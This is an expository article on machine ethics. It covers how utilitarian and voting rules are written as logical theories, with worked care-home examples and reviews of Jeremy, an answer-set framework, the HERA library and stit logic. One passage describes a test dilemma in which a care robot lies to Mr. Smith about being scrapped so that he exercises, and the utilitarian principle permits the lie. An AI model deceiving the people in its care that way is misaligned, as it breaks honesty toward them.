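# Utilitarian and ranked-choice rules as logical theories for machine ethics

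## What does it mean to write an ethical decision rule as a logical theory?

Machine ethics is the field that tries to build machines whose choices follow ethical principles. Researchers study how the machine itself should act, such as what a care robot should do when a patient refuses her medicine, or which way a driverless car should turn when every option will hurt someone. The work combines computer science and moral philosophy, and ranges from essays on what machines ought to do to prototypes that behave in some of those ways.

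One approach to machine ethics is to write the machine's decision rule in formal logic, so that a program can derive which actions the rule permits and a person can check the derivation. Two families of rule suit this approach when a choice affects several people who want different things. The utilitarian rule chooses an option with the greatest sum of individual utilities, where a utility is a number for how good the option is for one person. Ranked-choice rules need only each person's ranking of the options, and use a voting procedure to pick a winner. The term covers any such procedure, including instant-runoff voting, which Americans often call "ranked-choice voting".

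### Machines that reason from principles

The philosopher James Moor, in *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots* (2009), distinguished four senses in which a machine can be an ethical agent. The weakest covers any machine whose actions have ethical consequences. Robotic camel jockeys in Qatar qualify because they reduced the exploitation of children as riders, and a digital watch qualifies if it gets its owner to appointments on time. An implicit ethical agent is a machine whose designers built ethical considerations into it, usually for safety or security. For example, a cash machine must pay out the right amount, and a cockpit alarm must warn the pilot that the ground is near. The cash machine deals honestly because its programmers made it count correctly, not because it contains a principle of honesty.

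An explicit ethical agent contains principles and applies them to information about many kinds of situation. Where the principles conflict, it works out a reasonable resolution. The survey *Computational Machine Ethics* (Zhong, Song and colleagues, 2025) compares such an agent to a chess program, which holds a representation of the board and computes the legal moves from it. Moor's last category, the full ethical agent, adds consciousness, intentionality and free will, and its standard example is a normal adult human. Moor advised the field to aim for explicit agents, since full agency might never arrive and he thought that to stop at implicit agents was "to be content with too little".

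The boundary between implicit and explicit ethical agents is not always clear. Moor (2007), in *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics*, allowed that the two may sometimes differ only in degree. Dyrkolbotn, Pedersen and Slavkovik (2018), in *On the distinction between implicit and explicit ethical agency*, draw the line differently and do not count a machine as an explicit ethical agent if its decisions are fully predictable and under its makers' control. That would seem to exclude many systems written in logic, since predictability is much of their appeal. Moor's version is more useful for writing down decision rules because it depends on whether the machine contains a principle that somebody could inspect.

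Inspection matters because of how Moor proposed to judge these machines, which was to compare a robot's decisions with people's or ask the robot to justify them. He thought the justifications would be more credible evidence because people so often disagree about ethics. A derivation from stated principles is an obvious form of justification.

### Language, axioms, derivations and models

Suppose a robot looks after an elderly man at night. He is due a dose of medicine but is asleep. The robot can wake him or wait until morning.

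A logical theory needs a formal language, which fixes the vocabulary. Two names will do here, *wake* and *wait*, with two predicates, Harmful(x) and Permitted(x), and the logical words "for all", "if … then", "or" and "not". A language makes no claims. Its user makes claims by choosing some of its sentences as axioms, for instance these:

- No harm: for all x, if Harmful(x) then not Permitted(x).
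- Missed dose: Harmful(wait).
- No dead end: Permitted(wake) or Permitted(wait).

A derivation is a sequence of sentences, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier ones by a fixed rule of inference. Substituting *wait* for x in the no-harm axiom gives "if Harmful(wait) then not Permitted(wait)". The missed-dose axiom gives Harmful(wait), so "not Permitted(wait)" follows. This rules out the first of the two possibilities in the no-dead-end axiom, Permitted(wait) or Permitted(wake), so Permitted(wake) follows. Anyone can check these steps without knowing any medicine, and so can a very simple program.

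A model is a structure in which all the axioms are true. For the sleeping patient, a candidate model lists whether each action is harmful and whether it is permitted. Three such lists satisfy the no-harm and missed-dose axioms. Waiting is harmful and forbidden in all three. Waking is harmless and permitted in the first, harmless but forbidden in the second, and harmful and forbidden in the third. These two axioms therefore do not determine whether the robot may wake the man. Adding the no-dead-end axiom rules out all but the first list, in which waking is harmless and permitted.

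In first-order logic, where "for all" ranges over individual objects such as these two actions, a sentence can be derived from the axioms exactly when it is true in all their models. This is Kurt Gödel's completeness theorem. We can therefore show that a sentence does *not* follow from the axioms by producing one model of the axioms in which it is false.

The theory consists of the axioms and everything that follows from them, including any unwanted consequences. For example, the surviving list makes waking harmless. The axioms entail this because waking is permitted and nothing harmful is permitted. But nobody examined whether waking a frail man at night harms him. The conclusion comes from the assumption that there is always at least one permitted action. Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics have the same problem on a larger scale. The First Law forbids a robot to let a human come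 to harm through inaction, and Moor observed that robots that followed this law strictly might have to roam the world preventing harm, or block their owners' plans because most plans carry some risk.

Suppose the man says at bedtime that nobody is to wake him. To respect refusals, we add the predicate Refused to the language and two axioms to the theory: for all x, if Refused(x) then not Permitted(x); and Refused(wake). The theory now entails both that the robot may wake him and that it may not, so it is inconsistent, and no structure makes all five axioms true. In classical logic, an inconsistent theory entails every sentence of its language. A robot using this theory could therefore derive permission for anything, so it is better to check for consistency before the robot starts work.

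Switching the robot off whenever its principles clash does not avoid the difficulty, because a robot that halts at the bedside has in effect chosen to wait. *Implementations in Machine Ethics* (Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues, 2020) argues, against proposals to let machines act only where people agree on the ethics, that the decision not to act also has a moral dimension.

### Defining a rule, listing its properties, programming it

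A definition of a decision rule gives a condition that an option meets exactly when the rule selects it. For example, the sentence "An option wins if and only if no other option has a larger sum of utilities" defines the utilitarian rule, with ties allowed.

Listing properties is a looser way to describe a rule. A property constrains how an acceptable rule behaves, and more than one rule may have it. The standard example is the Pareto condition, which requires that y not win if every individual ranks x above y. The utilitarian rule and the common voting rules all meet this condition, though they often produce different winners. A longer list of properties may fit only one rule, or none.

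Social choice theory, the formal study of collective decisions, calls such properties "axioms", which can mislead. Endriss (2011), in *Logic and Social Choice Theory*, notes that this usage is inspired by mathematical logic but differs from it. In social choice theory, an axiom is a requirement that a voting rule may or may not satisfy, whereas an axiom of a logical theory is a sentence that the theory's writer asserts.

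Programming a rule means writing the steps by which a computer finds the winner. The program can count ballots in any order and take any shortcuts, provided that its output always meets the rule's definition. The definition is useful in practice because without it, people could check the program only against someone's memory of what it was meant to do.

### Five ways to choose for nine people

Both families of rule start from a profile, the list of all individuals' rankings or utilities over the available options. Endriss treats a ranking as a linear order, which means that an individual can compare any two options, never ties them, and prefers x to z if she prefers x to y and y to z. A ranking contains only the order of her preferences (ordinal information), while utilities also contain their strength (cardinal information). As Endriss points out, a profile of linear orders cannot express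 that one person's preference is more intense than another's.

In symbols, with uᵢ(x) for the utility of option x to individual i, the utilitarian rule chooses an x such that

Σᵢ uᵢ(x) ≥ Σᵢ uᵢ(y) for every option y.

Plurality chooses the option with the most first places. On each ballot, the Borda count gives an option one point for every option ranked below it, and the option with the highest total wins. Instant-runoff voting eliminates the option with the fewest first places, passes its ballots to their next choice, and repeats until one option has a majority.

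A Condorcet winner is an option that beats every other in a majority vote between the two, and sometimes there is none. Endriss gives a case with five people and options x, y and z. Two people rank x over y over z. The other three rank y over z over x, z over y over x, and z over x over y, respectively. Three of the five then prefer x to y, three prefer y to z, and three prefer z to x. The majority preference is therefore cyclic, although no individual's is, and every option loses to some other.

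For example, a system that runs part of a care home might have to pick plan a, b or c for nine residents. Their profile is as follows.

| Residents | Ranking | Utility of a | Utility of b | Utility of c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | a over b over c | 10 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | c over b over a | 0 | 5 | 6 |
| 2 | b over c over a | 0 | 6 | 5 |

Plan a is worth 4 × 10 = 40, plan b is worth 4 × 1 + 3 × 5 + 2 × 6 = 31, and plan c is worth 3 × 6 + 2 × 5 = 28, so the utilitarian rule picks a. Instant-runoff voting does not use the utilities. Plan a has four first places, c has three and b has two, so the rule eliminates b. Both of b's ballots pass to c, and c wins by five to four. In the Borda count, b gets one point from each of the seven residents who ranked it second and two from each of the two who ranked it first, which makes 11, against 8 for each of the other plans. Plan b is also the Condorcet winner,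 since it beats a by five votes to four and c by six to three.

| Rule | a | b | c | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian (sum of utilities) | 40 | 31 | 28 | a |
| Plurality (first places) | 4 | 2 | 3 | a |
| Borda count (points) | 8 | 11 | 8 | b |
| Pairwise majority (contests won) | 0 | 2 | 1 | b |
| Instant-runoff voting (final round) | 4 | out | 5 | c |

Each plan wins under some respectable rule. Plan a wins under the utilitarian rule because four residents care about it a great deal, though other utilities that fit the same rankings could have produced a different sum. The other five residents rank plan a last, so it loses a head-to-head vote against either rival. Plan b is nobody's last choice, but instant-runoff voting eliminates it first because each round counts only the top choice on each ballot. The Pareto condition doesn't settle the choice, since the residents do not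 unanimously rank any plan above any other.

As a logical theory, the example consists of the profile, stated as facts, and the definition of one rule, stated as a further axiom. With the utilitarian definition, a program can derive that the system should choose a. With the definition of instant-runoff voting instead, it can derive just as validly from the same facts that the system should choose c. A theory that contains both definitions and an axiom that the system chooses exactly one plan has no model. A derivation establishes that a choice follows from a rule, but checking its steps cannot settle whether nine people in a care home ought to live by that rule.

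### The case for logic

The most concrete benefit of writing an ethical rule in logic is that a robot's choices can be verified against it. Zhong and colleagues describe a robot that predicts the consequences of each action open to it, in a test world with a person and a dangerous hole. Louise Dennis, Michael Fisher and Alan Winfield (2015) specified that the robot should select an action after which it expects the person to be in the hole only if it expects the same after every other action. They used model checking, which examines every possible run of a formally described system, to prove that this property held in their scenarios. A hundred successful trials with a physical robot would not give that assurance. Zhong and colleagues note that the proof is only as good as the formal specification, and that the robot may still fail at a lower level, where software controls the motors.

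Another benefit is explanation. Dyoub, Costantini and Lisi (2020), in *Logic Programming and Machine Ethics*, argue that good behaviour does not earn an autonomous system justified trust, even when somebody has verified it. The system should also be able to tell a user that it did something because of x, y and z. They favour answer set programming, a rule language in which a solver finds the sets of facts that satisfy a program. A rule in this language has a conclusion on the left and its conditions on the right:

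permitted(X) ← requested(X), not harmful(X).

An action is permitted if someone has requested it and the solver can safely assume that it is not harmful. A program can explain a decision by citing the rule and the facts that triggered it.

The word "not" in that rule works differently from the "not" in the bedside example. Here the solver treats an action as not harmful if it finds no grounds for thinking it harmful, even without proof that it is harmless. If someone later adds the fact that the action is harmful, the rule no longer permits it. In classical logic, by contrast, adding axioms never removes a conclusion. Dyoub and colleagues regard this as a strong reason to use such "non-monotonic" logics in ethics, because ethical rules are mostly defaults that allow exceptions. For example, a promise is binding unless keeping it would cause someone's death, and a programmer could never list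 every such exception in advance.

Writing a rule as a logical theory can also help detect contradictions, and social choice theory has the longest record of doing this. Endriss describes many of the field's famous results as showing that certain requirements are logically inconsistent. Each requirement looks reasonable alone, but no voting rule can satisfy them all. Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem of 1951 is the best known example. Endriss adds that formalisation is a first step towards automation, which could lead to tools that reason about collective decision procedures automatically. This would be very useful to someone designing a care-home system, because a solver could show in the first week that a committee had asked for an impossible combination of properties.

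However, Zhong and colleagues observe that somebody has to encode every relevant fact by hand, and that the resulting systems do best in well-defined settings with specific assumptions. Moor thought the lack of common-sense knowledge was probably the most serious objection to the whole project. The bedside example supports his view, because its derivation is trivial and all the difficulty lies in the axiom Harmful(wait), which a doctor would have to judge afresh for each drug and each patient.

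### Learning from examples instead

The main alternative to writing out ethical principles is to train a program on human judgements. Surveys of the field call this the bottom-up approach, and call starting from an ethical theory the top-down approach. The names go back to Colin Allen, Iva Smit and Wendell Wallach (2005), who compared bottom-up learning to the way a young child learns what is acceptable from the people around it.

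Delphi, a language model from 2021, is the best-known attempt. Its developers trained it on a large collection of moral judgements about everyday situations, and its answers to free-form questions largely agreed with human judgement. Zhong and colleagues recount that members of the public then found inconsistent or offensive answers, and that they could change a verdict by rewording the question. Zeerak Talat and colleagues (2022) made the deeper objection that the training data record what people think, and that using them to determine what is right turns a description into a norm without argument.

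In 2020, Dyoub and colleagues listed poor generalisation among the faults of standard machine learning. Five years later, Zhong and colleagues counted flexibility in novel scenarios as the chief strength of bottom-up, learning-based methods, and the lack of it as a weakness of logic. The later judgement is the safer guide. The criticism that learned systems are opaque has held up better. There is no straightforward explanation of why a neural network reached a verdict, and Zhong and colleagues consider it dangerous to rely on learning alone for ethical conclusions.

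Inductive logic programming combines the two approaches, since it is a kind of machine learning whose output is a set of logical rules. MedEthEx, an adviser for health workers that Michael Anderson, Susan Leigh Anderson and Chris Armen built in 2006, learned in this way. An ethicist gave it the right action for each of a number of cases, along with estimates of how strongly each possible action satisfied or violated duties such as respect for the patient's autonomy. The program used these to form a hypothesis about which duties outweigh which, and it could cite that hypothesis when it gave advice. Dyoub and colleagues stress that such methods can learn from few examples. This suits ethics, where expert verdicts are scarce. People can also read and correct the learned rules, which they can't do with the weights of a neural network.

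### Where the field stands

In a 2020 survey, Tolmeijer and colleagues searched eight databases, followed up related work, and kept only papers that described a machine, or a language for ethical cases, in enough detail for someone to implement it. They ended with 49 papers and 48 machines. Two philosophers and a computer scientist then classified each one by the ethical theory behind it. After several rounds they could not agree on four of the papers, which they labelled "Ambiguous". If three specialists cannot tell from a paper which theory a machine follows, a user is unlikely to be able to. A formal definition of the rule would at least have given the specialists a fixed text to argue about.

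The March 2025 survey by Zhong and colleagues covers more ground, though they do not claim it is exhaustive. Logic is common among the top-down systems they review, and judging actions by their consequences is a popular choice of ethical theory, perhaps the most popular. About 70 per cent of the work that starts from rules or consequences is top-down, while about 80 per cent of the work that starts from datasets or examples is bottom-up. The field has no standard metric for comparing these systems.

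Testing is weak, especially for logic-based approaches. Most bottom-up papers in the survey include an evaluation, but nearly half of the top-down papers have none. Zhong and colleagues attribute this mainly to unfinished implementations, since many authors formalise a principle and work through a dilemma or two but never build anything that could run. Logic should have an advantage in formal verification, because a proof requires a precise theory. The survey's table of example evaluations lists four papers that used formal verification.

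## How is the utilitarian rule written for a machine that chooses actions?

Michael Anderson, Susan Leigh Anderson and Chris Armen built an early utilitarian program in 2005 and named it Jeremy, after Jeremy Bentham, the founder of utilitarianism. It follows hedonistic act utilitarianism, which holds that the right action is the one likely to bring the greatest net pleasure to everyone it affects. For each action, Jeremy needs a list of the people affected and three estimates for each of them: how intense their pleasure or displeasure would be, on a scale from 2 to −2, how long it would last, for instance in days, and how probable it is. It then computes

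total net pleasure = Σ (intensity × duration × probability),

with one term for each person, and picks the action with the highest total.

Suppose the sleeping patient who is due a dose of medicine has a roommate. Waking the patient would cause him mild displeasure (−1) for a tenth of a day, with probability 0.9, and would do the same to the roommate with probability 0.5. The total for waking is (−1 × 0.1 × 0.9) + (−1 × 0.1 × 0.5) = −0.14. If a missed dose would bring the patient severe pain (−2) for half a day, with probability 0.3, the total for waiting is −2 × 0.5 × 0.3 = −0.3. Waking has the higher total, so a robot following Jeremy would wake the patient.

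The Andersons expected a machine to follow this theory at least as well as people do, since people tend to guess instead of calculating, favour themselves and their friends, and overlook some of their options. They also accepted that the theory can justify sacrificing one person for a greater total good, and that it ignores what people deserve for their past behaviour. Dyoub and colleagues recount that Jeremy's makers responded to such criticism with another system, W.D., which follows several duties instead of one.

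Jeremy takes in numbers and returns an action, but it is not yet a logical theory because it contains no sentence that states what makes an action permitted. Once the rule is written as a sentence in a formal language, a researcher can add an axiom about patients' refusals and check whether the result is consistent, or prove that the rule always permits at least one action.

### The rule as a theory

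Take a fixed group of n people, and let u(i,x) be the utility of option x to person i. Two axioms then state the utilitarian rule:

- Total: for all x, W(x) = u(1,x) + u(2,x) + … + u(n,x).
- Permission: for all x, Permitted(x) if and only if Available(x) and there is no y with Available(y) and W(y) > W(x).

"Permitted" is an ordinary predicate here, like "Harmful" in the bedside example. It is not an operator from deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission.

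For the nine residents of the care home, the profile supplies 27 more axioms, such as u(1,a) = 10 and u(5,b) = 5. The theory also needs the usual facts about adding and comparing numbers, and an axiom that a, b and c are the only available plans. Without that last axiom, which is easy to forget, the theory has models with a fourth available plan worth 41 or more, so it does not entail that plan a is permitted.

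Substituting the profile into the first axiom gives W(a) = 40, W(b) = 31 and W(c) = 28. Any available y must be a, b or c, and none of these has a total above 40, so Permitted(a) follows. Plan a is available and its total is greater than those of b and c, so "not Permitted(b)" and "not Permitted(c)" also follow.

The bedside theory needed a separate axiom to guarantee that the robot always had at least one permitted action. The utilitarian theory doesn't, because a finite, non-empty list of totals always has a largest member. With infinitely many options, the guarantee can fail. If the options are worth 1, 2, 3, and so on without end, each is worse than the next, so the rule forbids them all.

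### When the number of people is not fixed

If a tenth resident moves in, the definition of W does not include her, and someone has to rewrite it with ten terms. First-order logic has no built-in expression for a sum over any number of people.

One remedy is recursion, which builds the total one person at a time. Let S(k,x) be the total for the first k people. Then S(0,x) = 0, S(k+1,x) = S(k,x) + u(k+1,x), and W(x) = S(n,x), where n now names the size of the group. These are first-order sentences, and a program can unfold them for any particular n. But we need induction to prove something about groups of every size, such as that the total does not depend on the order in which we number the people. First-order logic can state induction only for one formula at a time. Also, first-order axioms that allow groups of every finite size cannot rule out infinite groups.

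Higher-order logic can quantify over sets and functions, so it can define summation once, as an operation on any finite set of people and any function from people to numbers. This suits it to general proofs about the rule, but no program can find every valid consequence of higher-order axioms.

For a machine that has to decide about one particular group, it is usually easier to use a language with a built-in sum. Answer set programming has one:

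total(X,T) ← plan(X), T = #sum{ U,I : utility(I,X,U) }.

worse(X) ← total(X,T), total(Y,V), V > T.

permitted(X) ← plan(X), not worse(X).

The first line adds up the utilities U that individuals I assign to plan X. The second marks a plan as worse if another has a higher total, and the third permits any plan the solver cannot show to be worse. The same program works for nine residents or nine hundred. It needs no axiom stating that the list of plans is complete, since the solver assumes that the only plans are those it can derive.

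The letter I is needed inside the braces because the solver adds up a set, in which identical entries count once. If we wrote only U, the four residents who each assign a utility of 10 to plan a would contribute a single 10. The totals would be 10, 12 and 11, and the program would permit plan b.

### From an action to its total

These theories take the utilities of each option as given, but a machine usually has to work out what its actions would lead to. Berreby, Bourgne and Ganascia (2017), in *A Declarative Modular Framework for Representing and Applying Ethical Principles*, wrote an answer set program that determines the consequences of actions before judging them. They objected to earlier programs in which the programmer states that an action counts as intentional killing, because the programmer has already done the moral reasoning.

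The program was tested on one imagined case, in which a doctor has three experimental treatments for a terrible disease and considers giving each to 100 patients. One treatment, Gamma, cures the most patients, 50, but it kills 30 others, and 30 of the cures depend on their organs.

| | Alpha | Beta | Gamma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cured | 15 | 30 | 50 |
| Killed | 20 | 25 | 30 |
| Unchanged | 65 | 45 | 20 |
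| Total if helpfulness is the good | −5 | 5 | 20 |
| Total if respect for the right to life is the good | 60 | 50 | 40 |

The program has four parts, which Berreby and colleagues call models in the everyday sense, not the logician's. Two of them, the action model and the causal model, contain no ethics. The action model simulates each treatment separately, using a version of the event calculus, a logic for stating which facts an event makes true or false. (Limarga and colleagues have written ethical principles in a related logic, the situation calculus.) The causal model then links events into chains, in which each event makes true a fact that is a precondition of the next. In Gamma's simulation, a chain runs from the treatment through the 30 deaths to 30 of the cures.

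The model of the good gives each event a weight. The doctor in the example values helpfulness and counts a cure as helpful, a death as the opposite, and no change as neither. The program multiplies the number of people in an event by a weight for their group and a weight for the value involved. It then subtracts the results for bad events from those for good ones. Both weights are 1 here, so the total for each treatment is the number of cures minus the number of deaths.

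Finally, the model of the right uses these weights to determine which actions are permitted. Its rule for act utilitarianism forbids an action if another action has a greater total, and permits every action that it does not forbid. This rule restates the permission axiom in two steps, and it permits only Gamma.

The principle of least bad consequence forbids an action if its worst consequence is worse than the worst consequence of some other action, regardless of totals. The worst consequences here are 20, 25 and 30 deaths, so the principle permits only Alpha, even though that treatment kills more patients than it cures.

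Rule utilitarianism judges an action by the general rule it falls under. The doctor regards all three treatments as instances of one rule, "give uncertain cures", and their weights add up to −5 + 5 + 20 = 20. This is not negative, so the program permits all three. Berreby and colleagues describe the theory as looking for the moral rule with the best overall consequences, but their program only checks whether a rule does more harm than good. The verdict depends on how the doctor groups the treatments, and if Alpha were the only treatment under its rule, the program would forbid it. The printed code also has an error of the same kind as the missing I. For each action under a rule, the program records only the rule and the action's weight, so it counts two actions with equal weights as one. The example does not expose this because the three treatments have different weights.

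Berreby and colleagues then replaced helpfulness with respect for the right to life and changed nothing else. In their theory of rights, an event that involves people is good if it does not violate the right, so patients whose condition stays the same now count as much as those who recover. Under act utilitarianism, the choice changes from Gamma to Alpha. With 100 patients in each group, the total is always 100 minus twice the number of deaths, so cures no longer affect it. A doctor who said she respected the right to life probably would not mean that. Because the parts are separate, a reader can trace the change to one line of the program, which is a good argument for writing it this way.

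A reader can also catch plain mistakes. Some of them matter more in this kind of logic than elsewhere, because the program permits whatever it does not forbid, so a misspelling can make an action permissible. The program includes the doctrine of double effect, which allows a harmful side effect under certain conditions, including that the good outweighs the harm. The printed clause for that condition uses the name "benefitsCosts" for a verdict that is named "benCosts" in the rule that produces it. A solver that ran the printed text would never derive the prohibition, so it would permit Alpha, which is listed as forbidden in the published table of results.

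A different objection, made in *Towards Ethical Machines Via Logic Programming* (Dyoub, Costantini and Lisi, 2019), is that the framework judges an action by one principle at a time. The doctor therefore still has no final decision when act utilitarianism permits only Gamma and the principle of least bad consequence permits only Alpha.

The more basic difficulty is that someone has to set the weights by hand. Berreby and colleagues concede that assigning them is not trivial, and present their method as one of many. In the medical case, setting every weight to 1 treats a death as exactly as bad as a cure is good, which is not a neutral choice. The program also allows a death to count four times as much as a cure. The totals then become 15 − 80 = −65 for Alpha, 30 − 100 = −70 for Beta and 50 − 120 = −70 for Gamma, and act utilitarianism permits only Alpha. The result changes when a death counts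 three and a half times as much as a cure, and the logic does not determine whether a doctor should weight deaths above or below that figure.

### HERA

HERA, short for "hybrid ethical reasoning agents", is a software library that lets a robot judge the same situation by several ethical principles. *The HERA Approach To Morally Competent Robots* (Lindner, Bentzen and Nebel, 2017) gives three reasons for using several. A plan that satisfies several principles may be acceptable to more people, a robot whose principles conflict can hesitate and ask a human, and designers can give different robots different moral outlooks.

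A programmer describes a situation to HERA as a "causal agency model". The model lists the possible actions and consequences, an equation for each consequence that determines whether it occurs, what the agent intends by each action, and a whole-number utility for each action and consequence. In the runaway trolley case, a trolley will kill five people unless a bystander throws a switch, which diverts it to a side track where it will kill one person. Under the model's equations, the one person dies if the bystander throws the switch, and the five die if she doesn't. The death of the one has utility −1 and his survival 1, while the deaths of the five have utility −5 and their survival 5.

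HERA works out everything that is true under each option and adds up the utilities. The utilitarian principle permits an option w if and only if

u(all that holds under w) ≥ u(all that holds under v) for every available option v.

Throwing the switch gives −1 + 5 = 4, and doing nothing gives 1 − 5 = −4, so the bystander may throw the switch but is not allowed to do nothing.

*A Formalization of Kant's Second Formulation of the Categorical Imperative* (2018), which adds a Kantian principle to the library, describes HERA's core as a model checker. The programmer supplies one complete structure, and HERA checks whether the ethical principle, written as a formula, is true in it. The verdict holds only in that structure, whereas a conclusion derived from axioms holds in every model of them.

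HERA also sums over consequences rather than people. Lindner and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation that their models don't represent individuals, because some principles depend on whether a person who is harmed also gets something in return. To enter the care-home profile, a programmer would have to create a separate consequence for each resident's welfare under each plan.

Lindner and colleagues tested the library on the trolley case and two others. In the boat dilemma, an overloaded boat will sink with all four people aboard unless the crew throws the heaviest overboard. In the lying dilemma, a care robot tells Mr. Smith that it will end up in the junkyard unless he exercises, and the lie works. The utilitarian principle permits the act and forbids refraining in all three cases. Their Pareto principle forbids an option only if another is at least as good in every respect and better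 in some. It forbids neither option in the trolley and lying cases, but in the boat case it forbids doing nothing, since the heaviest person will die either way. The totals for the boat are 2 and −4, much like those for the trolley. A sum therefore does not distinguish a choice that leaves nobody worse off from one that kills a person who would have lived.

### Uncertain values and whole plans

Lindner and colleagues also tried to relax the assumption that the robot knows the utilities. In their example, a robot can bake a cake or kill three people and does not know whether humans value either outcome. It considers four models, one for each combination of the cake being good or bad (1 or −1) and the deaths being good or bad (3 or −3), and gives each an initial probability of 0.25. The robot then sees someone praise a cake. It assumes that people praise a thing with probability 0.8 if it is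 good and 0.2 if it is not, and updates its probabilities by Bayes' rule. Later it sees someone condemn a killing and updates again.

The robot's "belief in permissibility" for an action is the total probability of the models in which a principle permits that action. Under the utilitarian principle, its belief that it may bake starts at 0.5, stays at 0.5 after the praise, and rises to 0.8 after the condemnation. The praise makes no difference because the stakes for killing are larger, so if deaths were good, killing would be better than baking no matter how good the cake was.

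This measure differs from expected utility, the usual utilitarian way of handling uncertainty. After the praise, baking has an expected utility of 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 and killing still has 0, so a robot that maximised expected utility would already bake. The method also still relies on numbers set by hand. The robot learns whether cakes and deaths are good or bad, but a programmer has already decided that three deaths matter exactly three times as much as a cake.

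Most robots carry out sequences of actions. Judging each step alone would forbid any step that made things temporarily worse, even if it led to a much better result. Lindner, Mattmüller and Nebel (2019), in *Moral Permissibility of Action Plans*, therefore judge a plan by its final state. They add up the utilities of all the facts in that state, and the utilitarian principle permits the plan if no reachable state has a higher sum.

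They compare the trolley case with its footbridge version, in which the only way to save the five is to push a big man off a bridge into the trolley's path. In both cases, the total utility is 4 for acting and −4 for doing nothing, so the principle permits pushing the man as well as pulling the switch. They assign the act of pushing a utility of −1, but the utilitarian sum covers only facts in the final state, so that number affects only other principles. *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* (2019) formulates the principle differently. A plan satisfies it only if the agent can rationally believe that the plan creates at least as much utility as any *ethical* action available. If another principle rules out the push, it is excluded from the comparison, and doing nothing can satisfy the utilitarian principle.

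Checking a plan against the utilitarian principle can take an enormous amount of computation. Lindner and colleagues proved that the problem is PSPACE-complete, which puts it among the hardest problems solvable with memory that grows polynomially with the size of the input. All known methods for such problems take exponential time in the worst case.

The proof turns any planning problem, in which we want to know whether a goal is achievable, into a question about permissibility. It adds two flags to the problem, each worth 1 if raised, and makes everything else worth 0. The robot can raise the first flag at any time but the second only after it has achieved the goal. The utilitarian principle forbids the plan "raise the first flag", which is worth 1, exactly when the robot can reach a state worth 2, and it can do that exactly when the original goal is achievable. So even a one-step plan can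 be as hard to judge as a whole planning problem is to solve. By contrast, checking a plan against a principle that forbids intrinsically bad actions only requires examining each action once.

The utilitarian principle compares a plan with everything else the robot could have done, including things that have nothing to do with its task. If the robot's owner asks for tea, but it could leave the world in a better state by clearing the neighbour's gutters, then making the tea is impermissible. Philosophers call this problem the demandingness objection to utilitarianism.

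The theorem assumes that the robot already has a correct description of the world, and in HERA a person has to write that description. *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* (2020) objects that an agent cannot modify its causal graphs when it meets new information or a new environment, and Lindner and colleagues had themselves listed having to engineer the models as a limitation. Juno, a later re-implementation of HERA, also needs detailed models. *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)* (2024) describes its model of a smart home that controls the lights during a fire at night. The model has to include even "common sense" relations, such as that the lights will be on if something turns them on.

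### Good enough instead of best

*Towards a Formalisation of Value-based Actions and Consequentialist Ethics* (Wyner, Zurek and Stachura-Zurek, 2024) formalises a "satisficing" version of consequentialism, which accepts consequences that are good enough even if they don't produce the greatest total. In this framework, an agent gives each of its values, such as privacy or law enforcement, a weight that serves as a threshold. It also rates each proposition about the world on each value. A proposition is acceptable if its rating on every value is at least that value's threshold.

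For example, an agent might set its threshold at 1 for one value and 2 for another. A proposition rated 2 on the first value and 1 on the second fails, because the second rating is too low, while one rated 1 and 3 passes. The agent then favours actions that make acceptable propositions true and unacceptable ones false. Wyner and colleagues build this method on STRIPS, a standard planning formalism that describes an action by its preconditions and by what it makes true or false. They report a proof-of-concept implementation, but leave the choice between two equally acceptable actions to future work.

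The ratings are never added together, so a high rating on one value cannot make up for a low rating on another. Suppose the care home treated each resident's welfare as a separate value with a threshold of 1. Plan a would fail because it gives five residents nothing, and plan c would fail because it gives the other four nothing. Only plan b would pass, although its total is nine less than plan a's.

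Thresholds do not answer the objection about weights, since each agent now needs a threshold for every value and a rating for every proposition on every value. Wyner and colleagues allow an agent to mark a rating as indeterminate, and an indeterminate rating always passes. This is reasonable when the value is irrelevant to the proposition, as the taste of coffee is to a question of privacy. But if a programmer marked a rating as indeterminate because nobody had worked it out yet, the agent would treat the proposition as acceptable on that value.

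## How can obligations be derived from utilities in a logic of action?

In the utilitarian theories described so far, each action leads to one outcome with one total utility, and "Permitted" is an ordinary predicate of actions. Another tradition starts from deontic logic, whose sentences state that an agent ought to see to it that something is the case. The truth of these sentences depends on the values of the possible futures. An action rules out some of these futures but doesn't determine which one occurs, because chance and other agents also affect what happens.

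The philosophers Nuel Belnap and Michael Perloff built on Arthur Prior's logic of time to develop "stit" (short for "seeing to it that"), the logic of action behind this approach. Horty (1996) then used it in *Agency and obligation* to define what an agent ought to do.

### Moments, histories and choices

Stit logic represents time as a tree. A moment is a point in the tree, with one past and possibly many futures. A history is a complete path through the tree, so each history that passes through the present moment is one way the future could go. A statement such as "she wins" may be true on one of these histories and false on another, so the logic evaluates statements at a moment and a history together.

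An agent's choices at a moment divide the histories passing through that moment into non-overlapping sets. Suppose a woman can gamble or refrain. On history h₁ she gambles and wins, on h₂ she gambles and loses, and on h₃ she refrains. Her choices are the sets {h₁, h₂} and {h₃}. She can rule out h₃ by gambling, but she cannot choose between h₁ and h₂.

An agent sees to it that A on a given history if A is true on every history in the choice containing that history. On h₁, the woman sees to it that she gambles. She does not see to it that she wins, because she loses on h₂, which belongs to the same choice. Under this definition, everyone sees to it that two and two make four. A stricter "deliberative" version excludes such cases by also requiring that A be false on at least one history through the moment.

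### Dominance and the gambling case

Horty's definition of obligation borrows an ordering from the theory of decisions under uncertainty. Each history has a value. For two choices K and K′,

K ≤ K′ if and only if value(h) ≤ value(h′) for every h in K and every h′ in K′.

K′ dominates K if K ≤ K′ but not K′ ≤ K. This means that the worst outcome under K′ is at least as good as the best under K, and the histories are not all worth the same. A choice is optimal if no available choice dominates it. The agent ought to see to it that A if A is true on every history in every optimal choice.

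In Horty's gambling case, a woman can refrain from gambling, which is worth 5, or gamble, which is worth 10 if she wins and 0 if she loses. Neither choice dominates the other, because gambling is better if she wins and refraining is better if she loses. Both are therefore optimal, and since she gambles under one and refrains under the other, she has no obligation to do either.

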